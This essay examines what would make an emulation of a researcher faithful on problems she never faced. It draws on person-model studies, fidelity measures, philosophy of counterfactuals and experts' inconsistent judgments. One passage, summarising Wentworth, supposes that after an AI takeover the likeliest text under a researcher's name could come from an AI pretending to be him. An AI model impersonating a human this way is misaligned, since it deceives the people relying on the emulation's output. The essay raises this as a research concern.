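# What counts as a faithful emulation of a person on problems they never faced

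## What is a faithful emulation of a person?

An emulation of a person is a system meant to produce what that particular person would produce. Suppose a researcher has written about one set of problems for ten years, and someone uses the researcher's papers, drafts, forum comments and emails to build a language model that answers in the researcher's place. On the old problems the model does well. Its answers raise the same worries in the same order, with the same objections to rival theories. Then a colleague gives it a problem that the researcher never took up. It produces four pages that read very much like the researcher's work, but they may not be what the researcher would have written.

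No record can settle whether a copy is faithful on a problem that the researcher (from here on, the original) never worked on. The question has some practical importance in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, because several people there have proposed using such copies to work on unsolved research problems, for which no answer by the original exists.

### Kinds of emulation

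The oldest plan is to copy the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, described this as scanning one particular brain in detail and building a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. They used "simulation" for a model that has only some of a system's properties, and "emulation" for one that has all the relevant properties, including the internal causes of its behaviour. Because brains are noisy and probably chaotic, they counted an emulation as a success even if it drifts away from the original, provided it stays within the range expected of the original under the same noise.

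They also ranked criteria for success. The lowest is a parts list of the brain. A higher one is an "individual brain emulation", whose activity resembles that of the original brain more than that of any other brain. This standard is weaker than it sounds, because a copy could meet it and still answer a hard question differently from the original. A still higher criterion is passing a personalized Turing test, in which people who know the original cannot tell whether a response came from the person or the copy.

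If the low-level parts of a copied brain work as they do in the original, the copy will behave as the researcher would on unfamiliar problems, and nobody needs a theory of how the researcher thinks. But the technology to make such a copy does not exist. Scientists can map every synapse of a roundworm with 302 neurons, but according to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain*, doing the same for a human's 86 billion neurons is far beyond technical and economic reach. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away. Simulations approaching human scale have run on large computing clusters, but with simplified biophysics, according to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*.

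Today people can build a person-model, a predictive model of one individual that learns from records. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from a personalized assistant. The assistant is a tool customized for you, while the person-model is supposed to replicate you. Builders have three main techniques. They can put the person's material into the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. They can keep the material in a searchable store and fetch relevant passages for each question (retrieval). Or they can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the person's texts so that its weights change. It is unclear which works best. Of two earlier projects the paper reviews, one found fine-tuning better than prompting. The other found that fine-tuning captured a person's everyday chat style, while retrieval did better on opinions and preferences.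 Opinions presumably matter more than chat style for research.

In *Sideloading*, Turchin and Sitelew (2024) used a prompt as long as a book. They list facts about a living person, let the model answer, and repeatedly correct the prompt using the person's feedback. *Recreation of EA pioneer Igor Kiriluk* describes a replica of a man who had died and so could not give feedback. Its builders had 2,000 pages of his private communications, 1,300 pages of scientific publications and his mother's recollections, about 4,000 pages in all. They instructed a coding agent to role-play him and gave it a long-term memory of its conversations.

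*MirrorMind* (2025) is a more elaborate design for modeling scientists. It keeps an author's papers in a searchable store, summarizes how the author's interests shifted from period to period, and builds a graph of the author's concepts and preferred methods. To answer a question, the system loads the graph as standing instructions, finds the relevant period of the author's career, and retrieves passages from it before writing a response. The design assumes that a scientist's papers reveal enough about how they reason to apply that reasoning to other questions. Every person-model of a researcher needs some version of this assumption, unlike a brain emulation.

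### Why copy a researcher?

The usual reasons for emulating a person are research hours and trust. Software can run in many copies and faster than a person thinks, so emulations could do more hours of research than the person could. If an emulation does only what a trusted human would do, it will behave no worse than that human would.

*Just Imitate Humans?*, a forum post from 2019, offered both reasons. It described a hypothetical group of cooperative people in a house with a computer. Experimenters show them images, videos and files and record what they type. A learning algorithm then finds the most probable policy, meaning the rule that maps what the group sees to what it types, and the experimenters freeze that policy and run it in bulk. In the comments, a critic asked how such a predictor could concentrate on people's values and strategic reasoning without also modelling their biases,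 typical errors and stray memories. The critic was worried about wasted computing power, but the question also bears on fidelity, because somebody has to decide which of a person's quirks belong in the copy.

The household in that proposal is not based on anyone in particular, but later proposals name the people they would emulate. One suggestion was to fine-tune the best available language model on everything the staff of an alignment institute had written, and to repeat this whenever a better model came out. *Why there is still one instance of Eliezer Yudkowsky* asks why nobody has done this with Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders. It proposes giving his writings to a leading model with a clever prompt, assembling teams of hundreds of virtual alignment researchers, and having the digital Yudkowsky run very large numbers of tests on each new AI system. Some people have similar hopes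 for brain emulation, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers whether it could lower the risk while the first human-level systems arrive.

Replies to the Yudkowsky post were unenthusiastic. One commenter, who often has a model criticise drafts in Yudkowsky's manner, found that the results lack the "extreme unique insight" of the real one. Another objected that a replica, like the language model underneath, confabulates, loses track of the discussion and does not learn from experience, so it would be about as poor at alignment research as any other language model. In *Guardian Angel*, Gwern similarly argues that prompting a model with frozen weights will not suffice for a model devoted to a single user, and that the weights should keep changing as the model works.

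The objection about learning bears on fidelity as well as usefulness. A researcher who meets a new problem reads, tries something, sees it fail and changes her mind, perhaps over two years. A model that cannot learn while it works can at best emulate her first reaction. A memory of past conversations, like the one in the Kiriluk replica, partly answers the objection, though it is far from obvious that keeping notes amounts to learning.

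### Held-out questions and never-faced problems

Almost all the evidence on person-models comes from held-out questions, which the person being modeled answered but whose answers the experimenters kept from the model so that they could score it. A never-faced problem is one the person has not worked on, so there is no answer to score the model against.

*Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) recounts an experiment with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that shows how the held-out kind works. Researchers trained GPT-3, an early large language model, on Dennett's writings and put ten philosophical questions to both the model and Dennett. For each question, readers saw his answer mixed in with four from the model and had to pick out his. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and 25 experts on Dennett's work succeeded 51% of the time. The test is meaningful because Dennett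 answered the questions himself, so there were real answers that the model could fail to match.

The study closest to the case of the ten-year researcher also uses a held-out test. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers the first-author papers of 217 AI researchers, sorted by topic, with each person's most recent topic held out for testing. The model received the earlier papers and had to describe how the same researcher would approach the new topic, from motivation to solution. The experimenters then compared its output with the introductions the researcher had published. Most outputs borrowed particular methods from the earlier papers or attempted something deeper and failed. Human judges saw a successful transfer of the researcher's way of thinking in 2 of 100 outputs from GPT-5.1, the strongest model they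 rated. The judges agreed with one another only moderately, and these were models from 2025, so newer ones may do better. The results may also be inflated, because the test papers were public and a large model may well have seen some of them in training, so they would not have been properly held out.

A good score on such a test is evidence that the model will be faithful on never-faced problems only if those problems resemble the held-out questions, and there is reason to doubt that they do. The held-out questions are a skewed sample because they come from a researcher's published record, which contains the problems that she chose, could make progress on and thought worth writing up. People want an emulation for the problems she avoided, never heard of or could not solve.

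The only way to turn a never-faced problem into a held-out question is to have the original person work on it. This is practical for a ten-minute question, but for a three-year research programme it uses up the hours the emulation was meant to save, and for someone like Kiriluk it is impossible.

### Three levels of fidelity

Even where answers exist, "the model matches the human" can mean different things. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) recounts that the first language-model simulators of human behaviour were meant to simulate populations, and that researchers moved on to named individuals later. A good match to a population is therefore easily mistaken for a good match to a person.

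Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, give definitions that keep the two apart. Suppose many people answer the same questions on a numerical scale. The answer of person *p* to question *i* splits into two parts:

answer(*p*, *i*) = average(*i*) + departure(*p*, *i*)

A person's answer to a question can be split into the average human answer and a departure, which is how far that person's answer lies above or below the average. A model has item-mean fidelity if its average prediction for each question equals the average human answer. It has distributional fidelity if its predictions also have the same distribution around that average as the human answers. Individual fidelity also requires the model to predict each person's own departure correctly.

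An invented example shows how different these are. Ana, Ben and Cleo each rate two claims from 0 to 10. A model predicts all six ratings perfectly, but in a clerical error, Ben's predictions are then assigned to Ana, Cleo's to Ben, and Ana's to Cleo.

| | Claim 1: own rating | Claim 1: shuffled prediction | Claim 2: own rating | Claim 2: shuffled prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
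| Ben | 5 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Cleo | 8 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Values in order | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 7, 9 | 2, 7, 9 |

The same numbers are still there, so the averages and spread are unchanged. Item-mean and distributional fidelity are still perfect, and anyone who looked only at the last two rows would miss the error. But individual fidelity is lost, because the correlation between predictions and ratings across the three people drops from 1 to −0.5 on each claim.

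A model that has no information about any individual and predicts 5 and 6 for all three would have an average error of about 2.3 points, against 4.3 for the shuffled predictions. So a low error does not show that a model has learned anything about the person either. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that used simulated respondents and found that 35 had checked only item-mean fidelity and 11 distributional fidelity. The other six compared predictions with each participant's own answers, but none reported how well predicting the average for everyone would have scored.

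In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), models scored about 0.75 on accuracy with a person's full data and 0.73 with none, while their predictions correlated at only about 0.2 with the individual's answers. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) concludes that aggregate agreement is no evidence of fidelity to an individual. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports that gains in individual accuracy can also come with a worse match to the population. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues had models fill in a personality questionnaire from someone's social-media posts. The models did better on people near the middle of each trait than on those at the ends, and a researcher whom others want to copy hundreds of times is probably not near the middle.

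These departures are of two sorts. Some people rate everything high, and a general description can convey that. Other departures are specific to one person on one question, as in Ahn and colleagues' example of someone who likes jazz and dislikes cilantro more than most people do. Ana's are of this second sort. She is three points below the average on one claim and three above it on the other, so neither "sceptical" nor "enthusiastic" would predict both her ratings. Most of what an alignment team would want from a copied researcher is also of this sort, because the team would want to know what she in particular would make of a particular problem.

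The same levels apply roughly to research, though research doesn't produce ratings from 0 to 10. A model might give the approach most people in the field would try. A team of models might produce the field's mix of approaches in the right proportions, which could be quite useful. Neither would be an emulation of the trusted researcher, so people's trust in her wouldn't carry over to it. We can check the average and the spread on a new question by asking other people. To check how she would depart from the average, we need her own answer, and she hasn't given one on a problem she never faced.

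Is there a fact about what a person would have done on a problem she never faced, and if so, is it one answer or a range of answers? How much of her inconsistency may the emulation share? Which version of her should it match, given that working on the problem might have changed her mind? And what can anyone claim to have checked if there is no answer of hers to compare with the emulation's?

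## Is there a fact about what the person would have done?

When we call an emulation faithful on a problem the person never faced, we are claiming something like "if she had faced problem P, she would have done A". Philosophers call this kind of claim a counterfactual. They have argued since the 1940s about what makes counterfactuals true, and a few think most of them are false. If those few are right, there is no single answer for an emulation to match.

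Even simple counterfactuals are hard to analyze. Nelson Goodman's 1947 example, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), is a match that nobody strikes. When we say it would have lit if someone had struck it, we keep some facts, such as the oxygen in the room, and drop others, such as the fact that the match stayed unlit. Goodman wanted a rule for which facts to keep, but he could not find one that didn't already rely on other counterfactuals. With the researcher, we would presumably keep her training and her taste in problems, and drop the fact that she spent that year on something else. It is less clear whether to keep her opinion that P was a waste of time.

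### Nearest possible worlds

The best-known accounts come from Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973). Both compare possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have gone. Alan Hájek, in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025), summarizes both accounts before arguing against them. For Stalnaker, "if she had faced P, she would have done A" is true if she does A in the world most like ours among those where she faces P. For Lewis, it is true if some world where she faces P and does A is more like ours than any world where she faces P and does something else.

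The accounts come apart when worlds tie. Lewis borrowed an example about the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would both have been French or both Italian? Neither seems closer to how things are. Lewis concluded that "both would have been French" and "both would have been Italian" are both false. Stalnaker's original account has no room for ties, so one of them has to be true. More generally, he accepted a principle called conditional excluded middle. If we write P > A for "if she had faced P, she would have done A", the principle is that this is always true:

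(P > A) or (P > not-A)

Suppose only three approaches to P were open to the researcher. If the principle holds and she would have taken one of them, there is a particular one she would have taken, even if nobody can ever find out which. The emulation either matches it or doesn't. If Lewis is right, the three may tie. Then she would have taken one of them, but for each one, it is false that she would have taken it.

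The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* gives an argument for Stalnaker's side. Most people put the probability that an untossed fair coin would have landed heads at 50%, and the same for tails. Both can't be true, so the probability that one or the other is true is 100%, which is hard to explain unless the principle holds. Stalnaker later replied to the Bizet and Verdi case that "most like ours" is vague. However we make it precise, one of the two sentences comes out true, but nothing settles which way to make it precise. This preserves the principle, but it may then be true that either the researcher would have done A or the researcher would not have done A, with no fact about which. Someone building an emulation is therefore not much better off than under Lewis's account.

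We also need to know what kind of resemblance counts. Kit Fine objected in 1975 that a world where Nixon presses the nuclear button and a short circuit stops the missiles is much more like ours than a world after a nuclear war. Yet we think that if Nixon had pressed it, there would have been a war. Lewis answered by ranking kinds of resemblance. Roughly, the nearest worlds match ours exactly until shortly before the event, a tiny breach of natural law brings the event about, and the laws then hold without further breaches. Approximate resemblance afterwards counts for little or nothing. Without some such ranking, the nearest worlds where the researcher takes up P would be those where she gets nowhere and returns to her old work, since these change history least. An emulation built to that standard would be too pessimistic about her.

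### Does chance leave room for "would"?

In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, Hájek argues that most of the counterfactuals people utter are false, and that accounts based on resemblance wrongly count many of them as true. Suppose a coin will never be tossed, and that how it would land is a matter of chance. He argues that "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" are both false, because if some fact settled how it would have landed, the toss wouldn't have been chancy.

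The rule that a person would do whatever she is very likely to do leads to a contradiction. Suppose the rule covers anything with at least a 95% chance, and the researcher has a 95% chance of taking her usual approach on each of 60 unrelated problems. By the rule, she would take it on each problem, and therefore on all 60. But the chance that she takes it on all 60 is 0.95^60, or about 5%. The chance that she departs from it at least once is just over 95%, so by the same rule she would depart from it at least once. Hájek makes this argument with 100 million tosses of a coin that has a one-in-a-million chance of tails. Any threshold short of certainty produces the same contradiction if there are enough problems.

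Hájek has a separate argument that applies even if human thought is deterministic, based on how little a counterfactual specifies. He imagines a fragile glass with one tough spot on its base. "If someone struck the glass, it would break" is false, because the blow might land on the tough spot. "If she had worked on P" is much vaguer. She might have worked on P in the week after a rejection, with a gifted student in the next office, or after reading a paper that put her off the obvious approach. According to Hájek, if even one way of meeting the condition leaves A open, the whole claim is false. He allows an exception where the laws are deterministic and the condition is precise enough to imply the result. In a deterministic world, a condition that specified a brain emulation's exact starting state and inputs might qualify, but nobody who wants to know what a researcher would make of P has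 anything so exact in mind.

Most philosophers resist this argument because it also makes "if I jumped, I would come down" false, since physics allows a minute chance that the jumper's particles end up somewhere else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys the replies. Karen Lewis holds that in ordinary conversation we exclude such possibilities as irrelevant. Hájek replies that the chance was there before anyone mentioned it, and that people take the claim back once they hear about it. Leitgeb lets a counterfactual be true when the chance of the outcome it describes is high enough, and denies that 60 such claims together imply one claim about all 60. Kocurek thinks that most ordinary counterfactuals are unsettled rather than false. Stefánsson thinks they can be true even though things might have gone otherwise, because there are basic facts about what would have happened. On his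 view, that possibility casts doubt only on whether we know those facts.

These replies work better for the jumper's case than for the researcher's, which is much more like the coin toss. If she had a 70% chance of taking approach A and a 30% chance of taking a rival approach, we can't exclude the rival as far-fetched, and the 70% is a poor reason to say flatly that she would have taken A. Only Stefánsson's reply would give us one right answer in such a case, and nobody could check an emulation against that answer.

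### Molina and free choices

Theologians had already argued about basic facts of this kind. Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Spanish Jesuit, held that God knows what every possible free creature would do in every possible situation. He called this middle knowledge because it lies between God's knowledge of what must be so and his knowledge of what actually happens.

In 1977 the philosopher Robert Adams asked what could make it true that a person would have done something he never did. In his example, from the Bible, God tells David that Saul will attack if David stays in the town of Keilah. David leaves, and Saul never comes. Adams found nothing that could make it true that Saul would have attacked. There was no attack, and because Saul is assumed to be free, neither logic nor prior causes made one inevitable. Saul's character and intentions support only the weaker claim that he would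 probably have attacked, since a free person can act out of character or change his mind. This argument is called the grounding objection. Alvin Plantinga replied that he was surer that some claims of this kind could be true than that every truth needs something to make it true.

A person-model has only evidence about the researcher's character, habits and intentions. If Adams is right, these could not make it true that she would have done A, even if we knew them perfectly. His objection has less force for someone who thinks that her reasoning has sufficient causes, because the state of her brain and everything that reaches it could then together settle what she would have done. But we would have to say what reaches it, which brings back Hájek's complaint about vague conditions.

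### Deciding for patients

Doctors and courts have to act on claims about what a person would have done. Under the rule of substituted judgment, a proxy should choose what the incapacitated patient would have chosen. Broström, Johansson and Nielsen pointed out in 2007 that what a patient would have decided depends on both her values and the circumstances in which we imagine her deciding. Until someone specifies what to hold fixed about her, the rule does not pick out a decision for the proxy to get right or wrong.

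Suppose a woman with advanced dementia needs an operation. If we imagine her fully restored, with years of reading and conversation ahead, she would probably want it. If we imagine her lucid for one hour, knowing that the dementia will then return, she might well refuse. In both cases she is competent and has the values she always had. The New Jersey Supreme Court faced this difficulty in 1976 in the case of Karen Quinlan, who was in a persistent vegetative state. The judges imagined her lucid for an interval, with her prognosis unchanged. They had to specify this because the question "what would she have wanted?" leaves open whether to imagine her recovered or only briefly lucid.

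One reply is that the purpose of the rule supplies the details. We follow the rule out of respect for the patient's own values, so we should change only what she needs in order to decide, and leave her values and her medical condition alone. Context often supplies details in this way. In an example of Quine's, one person says that Caesar would have used the atom bomb in the Korean War, and another says that he would have used catapults. Either can sound right, depending on whether they are discussing his ruthlessness or his weapons. The reply narrows the options for the woman with dementia and favours the lucid hour. It helps less if she was always terrified of anaesthetics, because the purpose of the rule doesn't settle whether her terror is one of her values or an obstacle to acting on them.

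Another reply is to give up the counterfactual and ask which choice best fits what the patient cared about. A team could similarly ask which approach to P best fits a researcher's published work. That may be a sensible standard, but it differs from asking what she would have done, since people quite often do things that don't fit their published work.

### What a definition has to specify

We can't say what a researcher would have done with problem P without specifying when she encounters it, what she knows by then, how long she has, whom she can talk to, and what else in the world is different, and none of these has a natural default.

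Ruth, an invented researcher, published on AI until 2021, when she left for a job at a bank. Her papers mostly prove theorems about very small systems, but twice, when data were cheap and a colleague had the equipment, she ran experiments instead. An alignment team now wants her approach to a problem she never took up: how to tell whether the reasons an AI system gives for an answer are its real reasons. The team considers two sets of conditions. The percentages are what a perfectly informed observer would give.

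| | Ruth gets the problem in 2021 | Ruth gets the problem in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What she knows | The field as of 2021 | The field as of 2026 |
| Time | Two weeks | Six months |
| Company | Nobody | Her old experimental colleague |
| Other differences | Someone asks her for a proposal | She never left for the bank |
| She tries to prove something | 70% | 25% |
| She runs experiments | 20% | 65% |
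| She declines the problem | 10% | 10% |

Both sets of conditions are reasonable. The 2021 conditions stay close to the Ruth who wrote the papers, while the 2026 conditions are closer to what the team would want from her if she were available. If an emulation proposes experiments, it gives her most likely answer under the 2026 conditions, but an answer she would give only one time in five under the 2021 conditions. Studying Ruth further wouldn't show the team which conditions to use, because the two columns are compatible descriptions of her. If the team leaves the date open and weights the columns equally, it gets 47.5% for a proof and 42.5% for experiments. This makes Ruth look almost undecided, although she has a clear preference under either set of conditions.

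The row of other differences involves further choices. One is why Ruth never left for the bank. If she stayed because a grant came through, she is much the same person, but if she stayed because she had come to care more about AI, she may not be, and the team has to decide which Ruth it means. Another is whether other people's discoveries between 2021 and 2026 still happen. We usually assume that they do if they didn't depend on her. Suppose you decline to bet on heads and the coin then comes up heads. It seems true that you would have won if you had bet. That judgment holds the result of the toss fixed, even though it was a matter of chance and came after your decision. The philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser noticed cases like this, and Lewis admitted that he didn't know what to think of them.

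### Prompting a model and changing the world

The reason a person takes up the problem also matters. Suppose a researcher never worked on P, and all we know about her opinion of it is that there was a 20% chance she thought it solvable. She had a 50% chance of taking it up if she thought it solvable, and a 5% chance if she didn't. Someone who thinks P solvable attacks it directly 80% of the time. Someone who doesn't will usually try to show that it can't be solved, and attacks it directly only 10% of the time.

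We might imagine learning that she did work on P, and conditioning on that evidence. The probability that she thought P solvable then rises from 20% to about 71%, so the probability of a direct attack is 0.71 × 0.8 + 0.29 × 0.1, or about 60%. Alternatively, we might imagine putting P on her desk, which is an intervention. In the interventionist account of counterfactuals, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, we draw a diagram of what depends on what, cut the arrows that lead into the thing we want to change, set it by hand, and work out the consequences. Her opinion of P no longer affects whether she works on it, so the probability that she thought it solvable stays at 20%, and the probability of a direct attack is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 24%.

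A team that gives an emulation a problem presumably wants the 24% answer, because the team, not Ruth, chose the problem. But prompting a language model is much closer to conditioning. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* describes a text-predicting model as having a distribution over ways the world might be. A prompt selects the worlds that fit its words, and the model continues the text in proportion to how likely those worlds are. If the prompt is the title page of Ruth's paper on P, the likely worlds are those where she thought P worth her time, made progress and wrote it up. The prompt mostly excludes worlds where she got stuck and gave up.

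johnswentworth (the alignment researcher John Wentworth) draws this distinction in the post *Human Mimicry Mainly Works When We're Already Close*. In his ideal version, researchers' uploaded minds work for a long time in a stable environment that suits research. What people usually have in mind, he writes, is a model that predicts documents, such as one of his own posts from 2050. These could have very different results. If the model expects AI to have taken over by 2050, the likeliest text under his name may come from an AI that is pretending to be him. The simulated researchers avoid this because someone has chosen their world for them, and it contains no such AI. To get the same thing from a language model, he argues, we would have to alter its internals. Some work along those lines existed when he wrote, but he didn't think it robust enough to rely on.

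Describing the quiet research environment in the prompt would work to some extent. If a prompt establishes that a lottery assigned P to Ruth, her working on it is no longer evidence of what she thought of it, and conditioning gives the same 24% as intervening. But Wentworth points out that situations we don't want can also fit a description. If a model gives humanity a one-in-a-million chance of avoiding an AI takeover, and we condition on there having been no takeover, most of the remaining worlds contain something like a nuclear war or an asteroid strike, and very few contain researchers working in peace. One commenter replied that an unlikely condition need not be strange, since any exact sequence of rainy and sunny days is very improbable but ordinary.

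Another commenter proposed simulating a researcher who repeatedly wakes up on the same date, with written notes of all her earlier work but no memory of it. The real researcher would occasionally answer a query to keep the predictions accurate. This proposal fixes the date, the time available and what she knows, which is more than most proposals fix. But no researcher has ever worked this way, so her record is a weak guide to how well she would do.

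Wentworth was writing about models that only predict text. Developers now train their models further, to follow instructions and solve problems, so prompting a current model isn't strictly conditioning on documents. But I know of no reason to expect this further training to teach a model to hold Ruth's opinions fixed when someone gives her a problem she would have avoided.

### A probability for each answer

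Hájek thinks "If someone had tossed the coin, it would have landed heads" is false, but "it would have had a 50% chance of landing heads" may well be true. Adams likewise accepted that Saul would probably have attacked. Lewis can say the same when worlds tie, and so can Stalnaker when nothing settles which world is nearest. So although they disagree about "she would have done A", they could all accept "under these conditions, there is a 70% chance that she would have done A". Her target distribution is a list of such probabilities, one for each answer she might give under stated conditions. Each column of percentages in Ruth's table is a target distribution.

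Hájek has doubts about these claims too. A vague condition gives no definite chance, just as it gives no definite outcome. If the condition doesn't say how a coin is tossed, for example, it allows the coin to be dropped feebly from an inch above the table, and then the chance of heads may not be 50%. The chance may be a range rather than a single number. He also suspects that free acts have no chances at all, since a person can raise her foot with whatever frequency she likes. The first two doubts are reasons to state the conditions fully and to accept "between 60% and 80%" when nobody can be more precise. The doubt about free acts is harder to answer, but it is more persuasive about raising a foot on a whim than about choosing a method for a hard problem, where a person's training and reasons make some choices much more likely than others.

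Timing also causes some trouble. On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the relevant chance is the one that held shortly before it was settled that the condition would not occur. If somebody puts a coin back in a pocket instead of tossing it, that moment is definite. But Ruth drifted away from research over a year or more, and her chances of trying a proof may have changed during that time, so the team has to choose a date here as well.

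We can estimate a coin's chance of heads by tossing it many times, but we can't estimate Ruth's chance of giving a particular answer to P this way, because she never faced P. The closest we can come to repeating a toss is to give a person a problem she has already answered and see whether she gives the same answer.

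## How much inconsistency in the person should an emulation be allowed?

People who judge the same case twice often give different answers. A radiologist, for example, may read the same mammogram differently on different days. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this occasion noise and distinguish it from differences between people. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* summarizes the distinction. If one judge punishes bank robbers more severely than another does, that is level noise. If people respond differently to a specific case, such as one customer's insurance policy, that is pattern noise.

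Kahneman was mainly interested in the differences between people. Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, recalls the book's example of an insurance company whose executives expected their underwriters to differ by about 10% on the same case, when the actual difference was about 55%. The company wants to remove these differences because a customer's premium shouldn't depend on which underwriter handles the case. But someone who wants an emulation of one particular underwriter wants to keep them, since they distinguish her from her colleagues. Only occasion noise can excuse a mismatch between an emulation and the original. If Ruth, the invented researcher who left for a bank, would have given another answer on another day, it seems unfair to demand that her emulation match her Tuesday answer exactly.

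A changed judgment is occasion noise only if nothing relevant has changed. Social Science Space gives the example of a fingerprint analyst who sees only the print and calls it a match on one occasion and inconclusive on another, which is noise. If the analyst had learned something about the case in between, the change would not be noise. This condition is hard to meet with researchers, who read, talk and think between one look at a problem and the next.

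*Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that most occasion noise arises in the thinking itself, and that the senses and the act of responding may contribute only a little. If this is right, a person may often have no fixed opinion behind their varying answers for an emulation to find.

### Experts who judge the same case twice

To measure occasion noise, an experimenter needs people to judge a case, forget it, learn nothing relevant, and judge it again. Grimstad and Jørgensen did this with seven experienced software consultants in *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*. In three half-day sessions about a month apart, the consultants estimated the hours they would need for each of 60 changes to a database system. Six of the changes appeared twice, in different sessions and at different places in the list, so that the consultants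 would probably not recognise them.

On average, the larger of a consultant's two estimates was 71% above the smaller (the median was 50%). The correlation between first and second estimates was 0.7. Every consultant at least doubled or halved an estimate on some task. These are the estimates for one of the six tasks, in hours:

| Consultant | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 40 |
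| 2 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 6 | 16 |
| 4 | 7 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 80 | 30 |
| 6 | 40 | 40 |
| 7 | 7 | 8 |

Seven people is a small sample, but the conditions made consistency more likely. The descriptions contained less irrelevant information than is usual in the industry, and only one consultant spent less time than usual on the estimates.

Fingerprint examiners are more consistent. They compare a print from a crime scene with a clean print from a known person, and decide that the two came from the same finger (an identification), that they came from different fingers (an exclusion), or that the comparison is inconclusive. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, had 72 examiners rejudge 25 pairs of prints each, about seven months after first judging them. Nobody told the examiners that they had seen the prints before.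 The examiners repeated 89% of their identifications and 90% of their exclusions, and most of the changes were to "inconclusive". In one set of 265 correct identifications, they repeated 236, reached no conclusion on 20, and changed 9 to exclusions.

The long interval explains little of this inconsistency. Examiners also have to decide whether a print is good enough to identify anyone. They repeated this decision 92% of the time when they saw the same print again within days, and 90% of the time after seven months. So most of the inconsistency appeared within a week or so, before examiners had much time to change their views.

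The inconsistency was concentrated in the cases on which examiners disagreed with one another. Of 389 pairs of prints that really did come from the same finger, examiners had been unanimous about whether to make an identification on 257. Individual examiners later changed their minds on only 2 of those, and on 44 of the other 132. Difficulty had a similar effect:

| How the examiner rated the comparison | Same examiner repeats an identification | Another examiner agrees with it | Same examiner repeats an exclusion | Another examiner agrees with it |
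|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious to medium | 92% | 85% | 88% | 77% |
| Difficult or very difficult | 69% | 55% | 70% | 50% |

People who want to emulate a researcher are interested in difficult problems. If research is at all like fingerprint examination, the researcher would be least consistent on those problems.

The study also bears on whether an emulation should copy a person's mistakes. Ulery and colleagues retested examiners on 226 pairs they had wrongly excluded. The examiners repeated the mistake 30% of the time, while a different examiner had an estimated 19% chance of making it. The mistakes were therefore partly personal, but examiners usually did not repeat them. An emulation that reproduced every error in an examiner's record would be less like the examiner than one that reproduced about a third of them.

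We can't simply apply a figure from one of these professions to research. Ashton (2000) reviewed studies in which professionals judged the same material twice, either within one session or days to months apart. Most of the studies came from four areas other than scientific research: medicine and psychology, meteorology, human resources, and business. Average consistency varied by area and by whether the repetition came within a session or later. Ashton concluded that knowledge of this basic property of human judgment was "quite meager".

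### A tolerance band

If we know how much a person's answers vary, we can work out how far an emulation may stray from one of them. Suppose Ruth scores research plans from 0 to 100. She has a typical score for each plan, but her actual score varies around it from day to day, with a standard deviation *s* of 5 points.

If she scores the same plan on two separate occasions, both scores contain an error. The variances add up, so the variance of the difference between the scores is 25 + 25 = 50, and its standard deviation is the square root of 50, or about 7.1. If the errors follow a bell curve, 95% of the differences are smaller than 1.96 standard deviations, which is 1.96 × 7.1, or about 13.9 points. In general:

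largest usual difference = 1.96 × √2 × *s* ≈ 2.77*s*

Suppose Ruth gave a plan 60 points and her emulation gives it 70. The difference is less than 13.9, so it is no larger than the differences commonly found between Ruth's own scores for the same plan. If the emulation gives the plan 80, occasion noise is unlikely to explain the 20-point difference.

To find *s*, we have Ruth score a number of plans twice. We square the difference between her two scores for each plan, take the average, halve it, and take the square root. For the software consultants, we apply the same formula to the logarithms of their estimates. This measures their differences as ratios, which makes sense because a two-hour difference matters much more for a three-hour task than for a forty-hour one. The 42 pairs of estimates that Grimstad and Jørgensen published give an *s* of about 0.42. Multiplying by 2.77 gives 1.17,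 which corresponds to a ratio of about 3.2. All 42 pairs differ by less than this ratio. The largest ratio is for a task that one consultant estimated at 8 hours and later at 25.

So if a consultant says that a task will take 10 hours, an emulation passes with any estimate between about 3 and 32 hours. This is a very easy test, and it gets easier the less consistent the person is. The band is a factor of about 2.1 for the most consistent of the seven consultants and about 4.1 for the least consistent, though these figures are rough because each rests on only six pairs.

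The band is wider than it needs to be for an emulation that doesn't vary. Suppose Ruth's emulation always gives her typical score. When we compare it with her score on a particular day, only her score contains an error, so 95% of the differences are below 1.96*s*, or 9.8 points instead of 13.9. The emulation would therefore predict her next answer better than her own last answer does, so an emulation that agrees with her only as well as she agrees with herself can still improve.

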